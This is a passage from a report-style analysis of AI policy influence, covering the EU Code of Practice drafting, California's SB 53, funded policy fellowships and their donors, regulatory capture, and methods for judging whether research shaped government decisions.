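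Another dispute concerned the consultants the AI Office had hired to support the process: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank. Microsoft had given Wavestone a partner award in late 2024, Intellera belonged to Accenture, which works closely with several model developers, and the think tank's corporate members included Google, Meta and Microsoft. The consultants prepared meetings and, according to the investigators' sources, reviewed or summarised written comments. Someone summarising a comment can leave out an argument before any chair has read it, so this work wasn't purely clerical. None of the sources claimed that the consultants had distorted a comment. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties don't automatically create a conflict of interest but could be a political problem.

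The Commission didn't reply to the investigators before they published. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that in June 2025 the investigators took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who examines complaints about EU institutions. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) adds that the groups accused the Commission of not responding to their concerns.

Companies also had leverage outside the workshops, because they could refuse to sign the code. A civil society participant predicted that the Commission would concede just enough to get their signatures, since a code without signatories would be "a joke". Outside groups could only threaten to leave. Reporters Without Borders did leave. Others stayed because they feared the text would be weaker without them, even though their presence made the process look more inclusive than they thought it was.

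Brando Benifei helped to steer the AI Act through the European Parliament. He said that he and his colleagues had secured important provisions on fundamental rights and copyright in the final code of practice, but that model providers had also "obtained important concessions", according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general-purpose AI code of practice*.

### The Code's legal force

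The Commission and the AI Board approved the Code in August 2025. Companies including Amazon, Google and Microsoft signed it, but Meta refused. Signing is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act have bound every provider since 2 August 2025. According to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), the AI Office has been able to enforce them for new models since August 2026, and from August 2027 it can also do so for models that were already on the market when the duties began.

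A company that has signed the Code can use it to show the AI Office how it meets the Act, and the Commission promises signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. A company that hasn't signed has to show compliance in some other way, which may take more time and effort. For example, if Google and Meta each released a new model with systemic risk today, both would have to assess that risk. Google, which signed, could follow the method in the Code, while Meta, which didn't, would have to persuade the Office that its own method was good enough.

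The Code doesn't protect a signatory completely. Crowell & Moring's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Published* (2025) warns clients that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. Mishcon de Reya's *The General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2025) notes that the Code gives no presumption of conformity, which is the legal assumption that a company has complied unless somebody shows otherwise. Companies would get that presumption by following a harmonised European standard, once one exists and the AI Office accepts it. The text that the thirteen experts wrote therefore doesn't have the force of law, but it is for now the main description of what the law requires.

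### California's working group

California's experts had a less direct connection to the law. In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier AI by Senator Scott Wiener. Later that year he convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, according to the Transparency Coalition's *Complete guide to the California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025). Its leaders were Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Li Fei-Fei of Stanford University.

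The group published a draft in March 2025, took comments and released the final 53-page report on 17 June. It offered principles to inform legislation rather than the text of a bill, and summed up its approach as "trust but verify". On 29 September Newsom signed SB 53, also by Wiener, and the law took effect on 1 January 2026. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a law firm's summary, describes SB 1047 as a stricter version of the new law.

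To judge what the working group added, one has to compare its report with both bills.

| Subject | What the group recommended | What SB 53 requires | Result | Already in SB 1047? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transparency | More public information about safety practices and testing | Large developers publish a safety framework, update it yearly and release transparency reports | Taken | Yes, a published safety plan |
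| Incident reporting | A system for reporting adverse events | Developers report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services | Taken, with a narrow definition of an incident | Yes, reports to the Attorney General |
| Whistleblowing | Protection for people who report dangers | Protection for employees who disclose catastrophic risks or breaches of the law | Taken | Yes |
| Third-party assessment | Independent assessment, with legal protection for outside researchers | No compulsory audit; developers describe how they use outside assessors | Mostly left out | Yes, and stricter: a yearly outside audit |
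| Thresholds | Thresholds that can adapt and don't rely on computing power alone | More than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations in training, with extra duties for developers above $500 million in yearly revenue | Changed | Yes: 10<sup>26</sup> operations and a training cost above $100 million |

The last column weakens any claim that the report supplied the content of SB 53. All five subjects were already in SB 1047, which the same senator had carried through the legislature the year before, so he could have put them into a new bill without reading the report. SB 1047 had also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster, and a consortium to plan it, although a website that hosts a copy of *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* credits the report with informing the final provisions of SB 53, including the consortium.

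The timing is somewhat more favourable to the group. The California Legislature's (2025) analysis of the bill attributes the duties to publish frameworks and transparency reports to Assembly amendments of 5 September 2025, eleven weeks after the final report. The report may have persuaded legislators to go further, but the timing would be the same if Wiener had waited to see what the governor's experts would support before bringing back his old ideas. In that case the report would have affected when he acted and what he thought he could get passed, but it would not have been the source of the ideas.

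The limits of the group's influence are clearest in third-party assessment. Both the experts and the earlier bill favoured outside checks, but SB 53 doesn't require audits. A company only has to explain how it uses outside assessors, and a modest arrangement could be enough to comply. The legislature thus adopted the "trust" part of the group's motto more fully than the "verify" part. The state still has some ways to check, since large developers must send it their assessments of catastrophic risk (ZwillGen, 2025) and employees can report what their company leaves out.

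The thresholds in SB 53 also differ from what the group's advice might suggest. Newsom had objected to SB 1047 partly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models, whether or not anyone used them in risky settings. SB 53 still starts from computing power, but it uses the size of the company instead of the cost of training. It requires a state department to recommend updates to the definitions every year, which fits the group's call for adaptable thresholds. SB 1047 would have gone further by letting a state agency change the computing threshold directly.

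The incident rule covers only some adverse events. The theft of a model's weights, for example, counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. The group had recommended a reporting system in general terms, and the legislature chose the definition. When an expert report gives only principles, the people who draft the bill make choices like this.

The legislature's analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the sources, or sponsors, of SB 53. In California, sponsors commonly help to develop a bill and argue for it in committee. These three groups may have influenced particular clauses more than the professors did, even though the professors' report is much better known.

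The working group may have mattered most to Governor Newsom. He had vetoed one frontier AI bill and needed a reason to sign another, and a report by experts he had chosen gave him one. He might also have signed any bill that left out the audits and other requirements that companies had fought in 2024. The final Senate vote of 29 to 8 shows that the bill had comfortable support in the legislature, but it is little evidence of why he signed it.

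### Who had the last word

The two groups had different kinds of control over the result.

| | EU Code of Practice | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who appointed the experts | The AI Office, from volunteers | The governor |
| What they wrote | The text of the Code | A report on principles |
| Who could overrule them | The AI Office, the AI Board and the Commission; companies could also refuse to sign | The bill's author, both houses of the legislature and the governor |
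| What outsiders can see | The drafters' names and every published draft, but not who wrote which passage | The authors' names, a draft and a final report, and the versions of the bill, but not how legislators used the report |
| Force of the result | A voluntary way to meet binding duties | A binding law, with penalties of up to $1 million |

The EU's experts had more control over wording than California's did. They could add a risk to a list or remove it, and companies now organise their compliance around sentences that these thirteen people wrote. But the office they worked under had appointed them, attended their discussions and would judge the result, so they very likely tried to guess what the Commission would accept. California's experts weren't drafting clauses, so they could recommend outside assessment without first finding out whether the governor would sign it, but they had no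 say when the legislature left it out.

The Californians' preferences are easier to identify because their original report is still available and anyone can compare it with the law. The European drafters wrote a joint text that doesn't record their individual preferences. If Anderljung argued about incident reporting in January 2025, the published drafts wouldn't show whether he won or lost.

Two people worked on both the Code and the California report. Rishi Bommasani, a vice-chair for transparency in Brussels, was a lead writer of the report, and Anka Reuel, who worked with Anderljung in the fourth group, was one of its authors. They could apply what they had learned in one process to the other within weeks. But when the Code and the report agree, a legislator elsewhere shouldn't count them as two independent opinions.

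## What do fellows bring into government, and who pays for them?

Placement fellows prepare hearings and draft letters alongside an office's permanent staff, and they see proposals before the public does. But a funder outside government usually pays them, and that funder has chosen which experts are available to the office and often which subjects they know.

### Getting into an office

TechCongress recruits technologists who have at least two years' experience or have just finished a graduate degree. According to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*, applicants write two essays and a policy memo, and send a résumé with their name removed for an anonymous first review. Two interviews and a reference check follow, and the process takes eight to ten weeks. Applicants may list their published papers but shouldn't send them, because the staff don't have time to read them all. Someone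 who has written a taskforce paper therefore has to show the same ability again in a short memo.

TechCongress fellows spend their first three weeks learning how Congress works, including floor procedure, memo writing and oversight letters. They also visit universities, civil society groups and technology companies. They spend the next three weeks looking for a congressional office to join. TechCongress arranges meetings and gives advice, but the fellow and the office choose each other. TechCongress says no fellow has ever failed to find a place.

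The Horizon Fellowship does most of its training before its fellows leave their old jobs. The 2026 cohort trained part-time and remotely from January to March, according to a copy of Horizon's call on the jobs site PCDN. The course covered how the federal government works, memo writing, and policy debates on AI and biosecurity, and finished with a weekend in Washington. In April and May, Horizon introduced each fellow to possible hosts. Fellows can spend up to two years at a federal agency, a congressional office or committee, or a think tank, according to Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

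For 2026, TechCongress offered mid-career fellows $96,720 a year and early-career fellows $6,125 a month, according to its *Apply to Our Fellowship Programs*. Horizon also pays its fellows, which legislation allows even when they work for the federal government. White House Fellows, by contrast, were full-time federal employees and couldn't take a salary from anyone else, according to guidance the White House published during Trump's first term.

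TechCongress fellows must follow the ethics rules of the House or Senate, which, for example, restrict gifts and payments for speeches. They also sign a statement that they have no disqualifying conflict of interest. The statement covers past, present and future work, board seats and consultancies, as well as the financial interests of a partner or dependants. These checks could reveal that a fellow owns shares in an AI company, but not much about the interests of the programme's funders.

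### What fellows do all day

TechCongress fellows have no standard week, because each congressional office is, in the program's comparison, like a small business with its own culture. Many fellows read bills, follow the news, meet people who want something from the office, and advise colleagues on technology. A call for applicants reproduced by America's Future (2026) also lists writing legislation, preparing hearings and building coalitions. The 15 fellows of 2026 advise on cybersecurity, privacy, export controls and energy as well as AI, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*.

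For *TechCongress and Public Interest Technology*, Shorr (2018) interviewed ten fellows from the first three cohorts and seven of their supervisors (four Democrats and three Republicans). He asked the fellows which tools they had used.

| Tool | Fellows who used it, out of ten |
|---|---|
| Letters from a member of Congress to an agency or company | 7 |
| Hearings | 6 |
| Meetings in the office | 5 |
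| Roundtables | 3 |
| Internal memos and reports | 3 |
| Bills | 2 |
| Resolutions, amendments, commissioned studies, or finding facts quickly | 1 each |

Letters are quick to write and a newcomer can learn to write them, while a bill takes much longer than most fellowships allow. TechCongress tells applicants that fellows rarely get a law passed during their term. Judging fellows by legislation therefore misses most of their work.

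A technologist may help most in meetings with lobbyists and other visitors, since a fellow with the right background can ask about what a company has left out. Both fellows and supervisors told Shorr how useful this was. One of his interviewees also phoned other offices to talk them out of technology proposals that seemed misguided, and sometimes succeeded.

Some fellows became useful quickly. One noticed in the first month that an agency had failed to make legally required updates to its privacy protections. Another took over a departing colleague's role after two months. But another said he probably created more work than he saved at first, because colleagues had to fix what he wrote.

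Technical knowledge also has limits in this job. An engineer who knows encryption may know little about medical devices, and one fellow worried about sounding confident on subjects outside his field. Another, who had more policy experience than most, attributed his success to being "an activist more than a technologist". He meant that he could break a problem into practical steps, which is useful for any staff member. But the activist label fits awkwardly with TechCongress' recruitment notice on Diversify Tech, a jobs site, where it says it aims to avoid candidates with narrow policy objectives.

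### Secondments and training for existing staff

GovAI lends its staff to government rather than recruiting people for government jobs. In 2025 it seconded more staff, part-time or full-time, to bodies including the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Two of them supported the OECD's Strategic Foresight Unit. The scheme is meant for Research Scholars, who hold one-year posts at GovAI and want direct experience of policy work.

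A secondee can return to the institute with a good idea of what officials need, which should improve its research. The department gets an extra specialist without a long recruitment process. But the secondee still works for an organisation that wants to inform the department's decisions. In 2025, for example, GovAI published a report proposing a flexible regulator for advanced AI in Britain, a subject within the department's remit. A secondee who had to comment on that proposal would be reviewing an employer's work. Nothing in GovAI's annual report suggests that this happened, and a department could prevent it by keeping secondees away from their own institute's recommendations. The annual report doesn't state who pays the secondees' salaries.

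The Foundation for American Innovation's Conservative AI Policy Fellowship is for mid-career government staff, who keep their existing jobs. The foundation's Samuel Hammond told Transformer that technical talent is scarce overall, "but especially on the right". The foundation also co-sponsors a network for more senior policymakers, with dinners, expert sessions and trips to San Francisco to hear from AI companies.

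This approach has an advantage over placement because participants can stay in their jobs when the course ends, and their colleagues already trust them. But a few dinners won't give them an engineer's knowledge. The trips also give AI companies a friendly audience of people who may later work on the rules for those companies, so it matters who else speaks to the group.

### What happens to the fellows afterwards?

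GovAI reports that about 60 percent of its research fellowship's alumni have a longer-term role in AI governance a year after their fellowship. The rest are mostly in graduate education, temporary posts or other fields, including AI safety more broadly. GovAI didn't place these alumni in government, and the 60 percent also covers jobs in industry, since the destinations it lists include Google DeepMind and Anthropic as well as the UK AI Security Institute. It doesn't say how many alumni the percentage is based on.

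TechCongress has placed 123 fellows, and 30 of them (24 percent) became full-time congressional staff, according to its *Fellowship Recruitment and Selections*. If the 123 includes the 15 fellows still serving in 2026, the share among earlier fellows is about 28 percent.

TechCongress' broader figures are less consistent. According to its guide for applicants, roughly a third of fellows stay in government, a third go to civil society groups or think tanks, and a third return to industry in more policy-oriented jobs. According to the recruitment notice on Diversify Tech, over two-thirds stay in the "public sector". These figures roughly agree only if civil society groups and think tanks count as the public sector, which most readers wouldn't assume.

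Horizon had placed more than 80 fellows since 2022 and was training and placing another 35 in 2026, according to a copy of one of its job advertisements on MisuJob. Horizon reports that every fellow found a placement and that a large majority of alumni stay in policy or public service. A perfect placement rate shows that offices want free specialists, but not how much use the offices made of the fellows.

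All these figures leave out what the fellows would have done without a fellowship. The programmes select for ability and interest in policy, so many fellows would probably have entered the field anyway. Suppose 60 out of 100 fellows work in AI governance a year later. If 45 out of 100 similar applicants who narrowly missed a place also work in the field, the fellowship accounts for only 15 of the 60. If 58 of those applicants do, it accounts for two.

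GovAI could attempt this comparison. It received around 220 applications for each place in 2025, so it must have turned down many people nearly as strong as those it accepted. It has also built its first comprehensive database of alumni careers, and could follow a group of unsuccessful finalists in the same way. Some of these finalists will have joined Horizon or another programme instead, so the comparison would show what GovAI's fellowship adds when similar programmes already exist, but not what would happen if they all closed.

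The number of people in the field may also be the wrong thing to count. If a graduate takes a job at the AI Security Institute that would otherwise have gone to another good candidate, the institute gains only the difference between the two. But a fellowship might also start someone's career three years earlier than it would otherwise have begun, which is a long time in AI policy, and alumni figures don't measure that benefit either.

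The 30 conversions at TechCongress are better evidence than the rest because offices had to spend their own money to keep those fellows. TechCongress hopes that a useful fellow will persuade an office to create a permanent post for a technology specialist. But an office might instead hire the fellow into a vacancy it was going to fill anyway, and the total doesn't show how often each happened.

Shorr's evaluation doesn't settle whether the programme works. He says he wasn't trying to judge performance or look for weaknesses, as a typical evaluator would, and he put suggested changes in a separate confidential report. He still considered the programme's success "clearly evident" from its placements, its reputation, satisfied offices and two early conversions. He didn't compare the host offices with similar offices that had no fellow, so his interviews are much better evidence of how fellows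 work than of what Congress would have done without them.

### Funders and lobbying budgets

GovAI nearly doubled its spending in 2025, to $11.9 million. About 60 percent went on staff and about 20 percent on offices and equipment, partly to fit out a new office in London. GovAI names Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy as funders, along with many donors who gave through two online platforms. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is a grant-maker financed mainly by Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. GovAI doesn't publish the amount from each funder in its report, so a reader can't tell how much it depends on any one of them.

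Horizon received $30.1 million in grants from 2022 to 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which compiles US tax filings. Good Ventures, Moskovitz's foundation, gave $11.8 million, or 39 percent. The National Philanthropic Trust gave $7.5 million and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation $6.5 million. Both manage funds for individual donors, and a tax filing can list the manager without listing the donor. The public may therefore be unable to trace nearly half of Horizon's grant money to its original source.

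According to the notice on Diversify Tech, TechCongress's policy is to take no money from technology companies or other corporations, to accept no more than 20 percent of its budget from any one funder, and to give funders no influence over the choice of fellows, their training or their offices. However, Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, another database of grants, lists TechCongress among Horizon's recent grantees, so the two are not entirely separate.

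These budgets are not small next to what AI companies spend on lobbying.

| Organisation | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| GovAI | $11.9 million | All spending in 2025 |
| Horizon | About $10 million a year | Average grants received, 2022–2024 |
| TechCongress | $0.9–1.5 million | Estimated stipends for the 15 fellows of 2026, depending on how many are mid-career |
| OpenAI and Anthropic together | $6 million | Lobbying in 2025 |
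| Google | $16.5 million | Lobbying in 2025, on all subjects |
| Meta | $26 million | Lobbying in 2025, on all subjects |

GovAI's budget is nearly double what OpenAI and Anthropic together spent on lobbying, but the figures are not comparable as spending in Washington, because much of GovAI's money pays for research and fellowships in London. Lobbying money pays for direct contact with American officials. The lobbying totals also leave out much of what companies do to influence policy. Chalfant (2026), in *Debatable*, reports that Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have begun spending on politics to influence AI rules.

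The stipends for a whole TechCongress cohort would cost at most a quarter as much as the two companies' lobbying, and they give 15 offices a specialist for most of a year. This fairly modest philanthropic programme may attract so much suspicion because its fellows work inside offices where lobbyists have to ask for a meeting.

### The charge against Open Philanthropy

In October 2023, Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Politico described them as part of a network pushing policymakers to put "AI apocalypse" at the top of their agenda, which could crowd out other concerns and benefit leading AI companies with links to the network. Lazzaro (2023), summarising the report in Fortune, named OpenAI and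 Anthropic among those companies and called the influence covert.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher, argued that only a few large firms could cope with a rule requiring a licence to develop advanced models. On this argument, a campaign against catastrophic risk that led to such a rule could protect those firms from competition, even if everyone in the campaign was sincere.

Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, replied that it was separate from Horizon and had no say in screening, training or placing fellows, according to The New American, a conservative magazine that shares Politico's suspicions. He also said that Horizon's founders had started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy, until they had a legal entity that could pay the fellows directly. That explains the early payments, but also confirms that the two organisations were close at the beginning.

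A funder can influence who ends up in government without choosing individual fellows. If it pays for a programme on AI and biosecurity rather than one on housing or consumer debt, the programme will recruit people who care about AI and biosecurity. Horizon also teaches its fellows the main debates before they meet an office. Levine's answer covers direct control but not this broader influence.

The host offices limit the influence, since they interview the fellows, set their tasks and can ignore their advice. Shorr found that seven of ten offices' decisions to take a fellow depended mainly on the member's committee assignments, which means many offices already needed help before they had a candidate. An office that refuses a fellow paid with Moskovitz's money may rely more on company briefings, unless it can pay for a specialist itself.

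Politico's report usefully established who was paying for the fellows. It is much harder to show that the fellows changed what Congress did, because that means identifying a decision that would have been different without them. Later policy doesn't fit the predicted benefit to companies very well either, since the White House's AI Action Plan had no general guardrails, let alone a licensing system.

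The criticism has continued anyway. The Washington Examiner later reported, in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, that Horizon received $2.9 million in initial funding from Open Philanthropy. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members prioritise catastrophic risks from AI. The Examiner noted that effective altruists and national security hawks both tend to favour export controls on chips to slow China's military use of AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued that American firms aren't short of advanced chips, so the supposed network and one of its supposed beneficiaries seem to disagree about export controls.

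Horizon has more than doubled its cohort size since it began. The Foundation for American Innovation's programme now gives conservative offices another source of training, which makes it harder for any one funder to define what counts as AI expertise. That helps only if people listen to more than one side, and an office is likely to prefer a programme it already agrees with.

### Regulatory capture and the AI companies

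The other common complaint is that fellowships have too many ties to the technology industry. Critics fear regulatory capture, a term they often use for any policy that a company likes. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) defines capture more narrowly, as policy that goes against the public interest and results from industry's influence on policymakers. Under this definition, a law that companies helped to write isn't capture if it serves the public interest.

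Kevin Wei conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts for the study in January and February 2024. Each lasted 40 to 60 minutes, and one was with a group. Two were with current or former congressional staff, five with academics and other researchers, and ten with people at think tanks, advocacy groups and a foundation, four of these in Europe. The team found its interviewees through lists of experts, web searches and referrals. It didn't approach anyone currently working for a company that develops general-purpose models.

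Wei showed the interviewees a table of ways industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI. Two other members of the team then coded the transcripts independently. The most common answers were:

| Channel of influence | Interviews, out of 17 |
|---|---|
| Agenda-setting: steering which problems officials consider | 15 |
| Advocacy: taking part directly in policymaking, for instance by lobbying | 13 |
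| Academic capture: influencing the researchers whom officials consult | 10 |
| Information management: controlling what officials get to know | 9 |
| Status: benefiting from officials' respect for the industry | 7 |
| Media capture: influencing the press | 7 |

Most interviewees did not believe that industry had already captured American policy on general-purpose AI, but many worried about its influence. They mainly feared that companies would get weak rules or none. This is the opposite of Raji's concern about licensing, and it matches what the large companies asked of the EU's drafters a year later.

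The counts show which channels these experts recognised on a list, not how often companies use them or how often they work. Most interviewees also came from research or advocacy organisations, which compete with companies for officials' attention and so have reason to notice the companies' influence. The interviews date from early 2024, so they don't cover lobbying in 2026. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) is much harsher and describes AI companies' influence as a growing threat to the rule of law.

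Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that companies capture regulators through public comments alone. A company could still capture a regulator through private meetings or the people it hires.

Wei's definition of capture applies only to industry, so Open Philanthropy, as a charity, can't capture a regulator on its own behalf. But some of the mechanisms he describes, such as shared backgrounds, networks of friends and control over which problems seem urgent, would work just as well for a foundation. His team recommends independent funding for AI policy work and more technical expertise in government. Fellowships can provide this expertise, but large foundations are among the few organisations able to pay for them, so following this advice could increase dependence on a few donors. Public money would reduce that dependence, although even Kosar, who wants Congress to hire its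 own experts, regards privately funded fellowships as broadly positive.

People who accept that government needs outside knowledge still disagree about how closely it should work with companies. Chalfant collected three views in April 2026. Jeff Hauser of the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group, wants officials to collect information from AI companies but not let them write their own rules. Vivek Chilukuri of the Center for a New American Security argues that governments know so little about AI that they need industry's help, though he also blames campaign finance and the movement of staff between government and industry for destroying trust. Nathan Leamer, whose group has ties to a pro-AI political fund, calls keeping companies at arm's length a "dangerous fantasy". Despite their differences, Hauser and Chilukuri both want officials who can question what a company tells them.

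### From the White House to OpenAI

Dean Ball moved from government to a think tank to an AI company within about eighteen months. He spent much of 2025 advising the White House on emerging technology and then joined the Foundation for American Innovation. In June 2026 he announced that he would lead a new team at OpenAI called Strategic Futures, according to Page's *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (2026).

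A company has good reason to hire Ball, who knows how the White House works, because a government order can force it to withdraw a product in an evening. On 12 June, while Page was interviewing him, the Department of Commerce told Anthropic that it had put two of the company's newest models under an export control. Anthropic said it would have to disable both models for all customers to comply.

None of this shows that Ball favoured OpenAI while he was advising the government. Showing that would require evidence that the prospect of a job affected his advice, and that the advice changed a decision. It would also help to know when he and OpenAI first discussed the post, and whether he had dealt with matters in which the company had a stake.

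Fellows can face the same temptation at an earlier stage of their careers. TechCongress asks them to declare future work, but they can't declare a job that nobody has offered yet. A fellow who hopes to join an AI company might hesitate to embarrass it at a hearing, even if they have had no contact. Congress could require former fellows to wait a year before working for a company affected by their advice. That would weaken the temptation, but it might also put off good engineers who want to spend a year in government and then return to industry, as about a third of TechCongress fellows do.

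## How can anyone tell whether a paper changed a decision?

A government can cite a paper that had no effect on its decision or follow one without mentioning it, so citations alone are an unreliable measure of influence. An evaluator first has to define what counts as using a taskforce's work. It is harder to then separate the paper's effect from that of everything else the officials heard.

### Three kinds of use

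Carol Weiss, an American scholar who had worked extensively with the US government, described seven ways of using research in a 1979 article. She was sceptical of the most obvious one, in which officials face a problem, research supplies the missing facts and the officials decide. According to *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, AcaWiki's summary of her article, this requires a well-defined decision that depends at least partly on information. The findings also have to be clear, reach the people in charge while they are still deciding, and not run counter to strong political interests. Weiss thought studies occasionally affected decisions directly, but usually minor ones.

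Researchers now commonly distinguish three ways a paper can be used. One is instrumental use, where the paper changes a particular decision. This would have happened, for example, if California's legislators read the taskforce's paper on incident escalation and therefore removed SB 53's condition that a theft of model weights must cause harm.

Conceptual use changes how officials think about a problem. When GovAI announced its policy team, one of the first questions it planned to study was whether governments could govern AI through computing power. The EU, California and South Korea now use the amount of computation used to train a model to help decide whether it needs extra rules. An official who thinks about AI this way has absorbed an idea from research, but probably couldn't say which paper or conversation it came from.

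Symbolic use supports a decision that officials have already made. Governor Newsom used the California report symbolically if he had already decided to sign SB 53 and only wanted expert support. Scientists often complain about this, but the National Research Council's *Using Science as Evidence in Public Policy* (2012) is less critical of it, because opponents find it harder to ignore an argument backed by evidence.

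Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career bringing research and policy closer together, believes that conceptual use is far more common than instrumental use. Davies and Nutley (2015), in *Guidance in the Development of New Empirical Research*, also criticise the habit of looking only for a single official who reads a study and applies it. They have a point, but a research group that can't name any decision it changed can always claim conceptual use by saying that it changed the debate, which is hard to disprove. Asking officials may not settle the question, since the National Research Council doubts that they can tell the different uses apart in their own work.

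### A ladder of claims

Groups often describe their influence in vague words like "informed" and "shaped", so it helps to sort these statements by how much influence the group is claiming.

| Claim | What would show it | Why it might still mean little |
|---|---|---|
| The group published the paper | The paper | Nobody in government may have opened it |
| An official read it | Comments on a draft, or questions at a briefing | The official may have disagreed, or had no say |
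| A government document cites it | The reference | The author may have added it after the decision |
| An official reports using it | A statement, preferably with details | The official may be polite or mistaken |
| The text of a rule matches it | The two texts side by side | Both may have taken the idea from somewhere else |
| The outcome depended on it | Evidence that the decision would otherwise have been different | The decision may still have been a bad one |

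A higher claim on the ladder can be true even if a lower one is false. For example, a rule might match a paper that no official opened if both borrowed from an older law. An official's detailed account can also be stronger evidence than a match in wording, even though it is lower on the ladder. Only the last claim is about what would have happened without the paper (the counterfactual).

The policy engagement part of GovAI's annual report for 2025 makes a good exercise.

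| What GovAI reports | Highest claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A survey on thresholds for advanced AI, carried out with the OECD | Published |
| Engagement with US policymakers on exports, labour data and the cost of data centres | Read, or at least heard |
| Expert opinions on the scope of the AI Act, through the Commission's Joint Research Centre | Read |
| Feedback to AI companies on their safety frameworks | Read, but by companies |
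| Attendance at the Paris summit, and contact with the hosts of the Indian one | None, since this is only contact |
| Markus Anderljung's work as vice-chair for the EU Code, and two secondees at the OECD | None, since these are people's roles and no paper is involved |

Nothing here shows even a citation of GovAI's work. GovAI may well have had more influence than it reports, and by using modest verbs ("engaged", "provided", "offered") it claims little more than it could know. But a donor couldn't learn from the report which decision went differently because of GovAI. The report calls 2025 GovAI's most active year to date for policy engagement. GovAI's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) used the same phrase about 2024, and both can be true even if no decision changed.

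The earlier report was bolder in one respect. GovAI's director wrote in it that a range of initiatives had drawn on the group's outputs and expertise, including the EU Code, an international report on AI risks and leading companies' safety frameworks. This is a claim that the work was used, but it comes from GovAI, not from the users. In two of the three cases, GovAI's own people were among the users. Anderljung helped to draft the Code, and GovAI lists its director and another researcher as writers of the International AI Safety Report. Their involvement makes the claim easy to believe but weaker as evidence of outside demand, because they may have brought in work that nobody else on the project would have chosen.

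### Counting citations

Databases such as Overton collect policy documents and match their references to published research. An evaluator can look up a paper, count the government documents that cite it and read the passages that mention it. This takes little effort and anyone can repeat it, so it's a sensible place to start.

The count misses most of the ways officials use research inside their offices. Laws rarely have footnotes, and officials don't publish the memos in which they compare options. If a UK official borrowed the crisis-planning team's scoring method for an internal exercise, the count wouldn't include it. It also misses influence that passes through another group. GovAI expected to leave much of the advocacy for its ideas to others, so a ministry might cite a campaign group's briefing that took its argument from GovAI.

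Citations can also exaggerate influence, since agencies often cite a comment without changing the rule, as Love found. One agency might cite a paper five times in a series of reports, which amounts to a single use. The evaluator has to read the passages that cite the paper to see whether the official accepted the argument, rejected it or just listed the paper as background.

Tran and colleagues counted references in public comments on AI, but their count covers only what reached the agencies. To measure whether the agencies used it, someone would have to trace the references into the agencies' own documents and check what changed.

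### Comparing texts

Another method is to compare the paper with successive versions of the rule. The evaluator lists the paper's specific proposals, finds the first version in which each one appears and checks whether the paper came out before it. The evaluator then looks for earlier sources of the same ideas, which can reverse the conclusion. For example, the California report matches SB 53 on several subjects, but so does the bill that Newsom vetoed before the report existed.

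When a paper and a later rule share a common idea, that is weak evidence that the paper influenced the rule. Dozens of groups have asked for incident reporting, so a rule that requires it could have come from any of them or from none. A shared oddity, such as an unusual threshold or an invented term, is better evidence, and a shared mistake is better still. If a taskforce gave the wrong date for a foreign law and a ministry's paper repeated the date, the ministry very probably took it from the taskforce or from someone who had copied it.

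Replies to consultations are well suited to tracing influence because they are dated and request specific changes. GovAI sent three to NIST, the US standards institute, in 2024. An evaluator could compare each request with NIST's later guidance and with other groups' replies.

Lawyers rewrite proposals, so a paper may influence a rule even if the two share no wording. Researchers also often borrow the vocabulary of an official draft, partly to make themselves useful, and their paper will then resemble the final rule whether or not anyone read it.

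### Interviews and contribution analysis

An evaluator can also ask the officials what options they considered, when the choice narrowed, and what people relied on. Starting with the decision works better than starting with the paper. If an official mentions the paper without prompting, that is much stronger evidence of influence than a yes to "Did you find it useful?" An opponent of the final rule is a particularly good source because they have no reason to flatter its supporters.

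Officials forget, and they tend to be kind to people who gave them free help. They may also prefer to present a decision as their own. If they are asked what would have happened without the paper, they also have to guess. GovAI asked its fellowship alumni a similar question in 2024. On average, they estimated that the programme had accelerated their careers by a year and increased their future impact by 50 percent. The first figure is reasonable to ask for, since people know what other jobs they were considering, but it's hard to see how anyone could estimate the second.

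An evaluator can organize this evidence with contribution analysis, which starts with a written account of how the paper would have led to the decision. For the paper on incident escalation, the account might be that a drafter reads it, accepts that a theft of model weights matters even before anyone is harmed, and proposes new wording that the legislature adopts. The evaluator looks for evidence of each step and gives equal scrutiny to other explanations, such as a theft in the news or pressure from the security services. If the evidence supports each step and the other explanations don't fully account for the decision, the evaluator concludes that the paper contributed.

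This suits policymaking, where decisions usually have several causes. It also shows where an attempt failed, for example when the drafter agreed but the committee struck out the wording. But "contributed" can mean anything from supplying a decisive argument to writing a paragraph that somebody skimmed. A group that evaluates itself after the decision can almost always write an account in which it contributed.

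### Tests that a claim can fail

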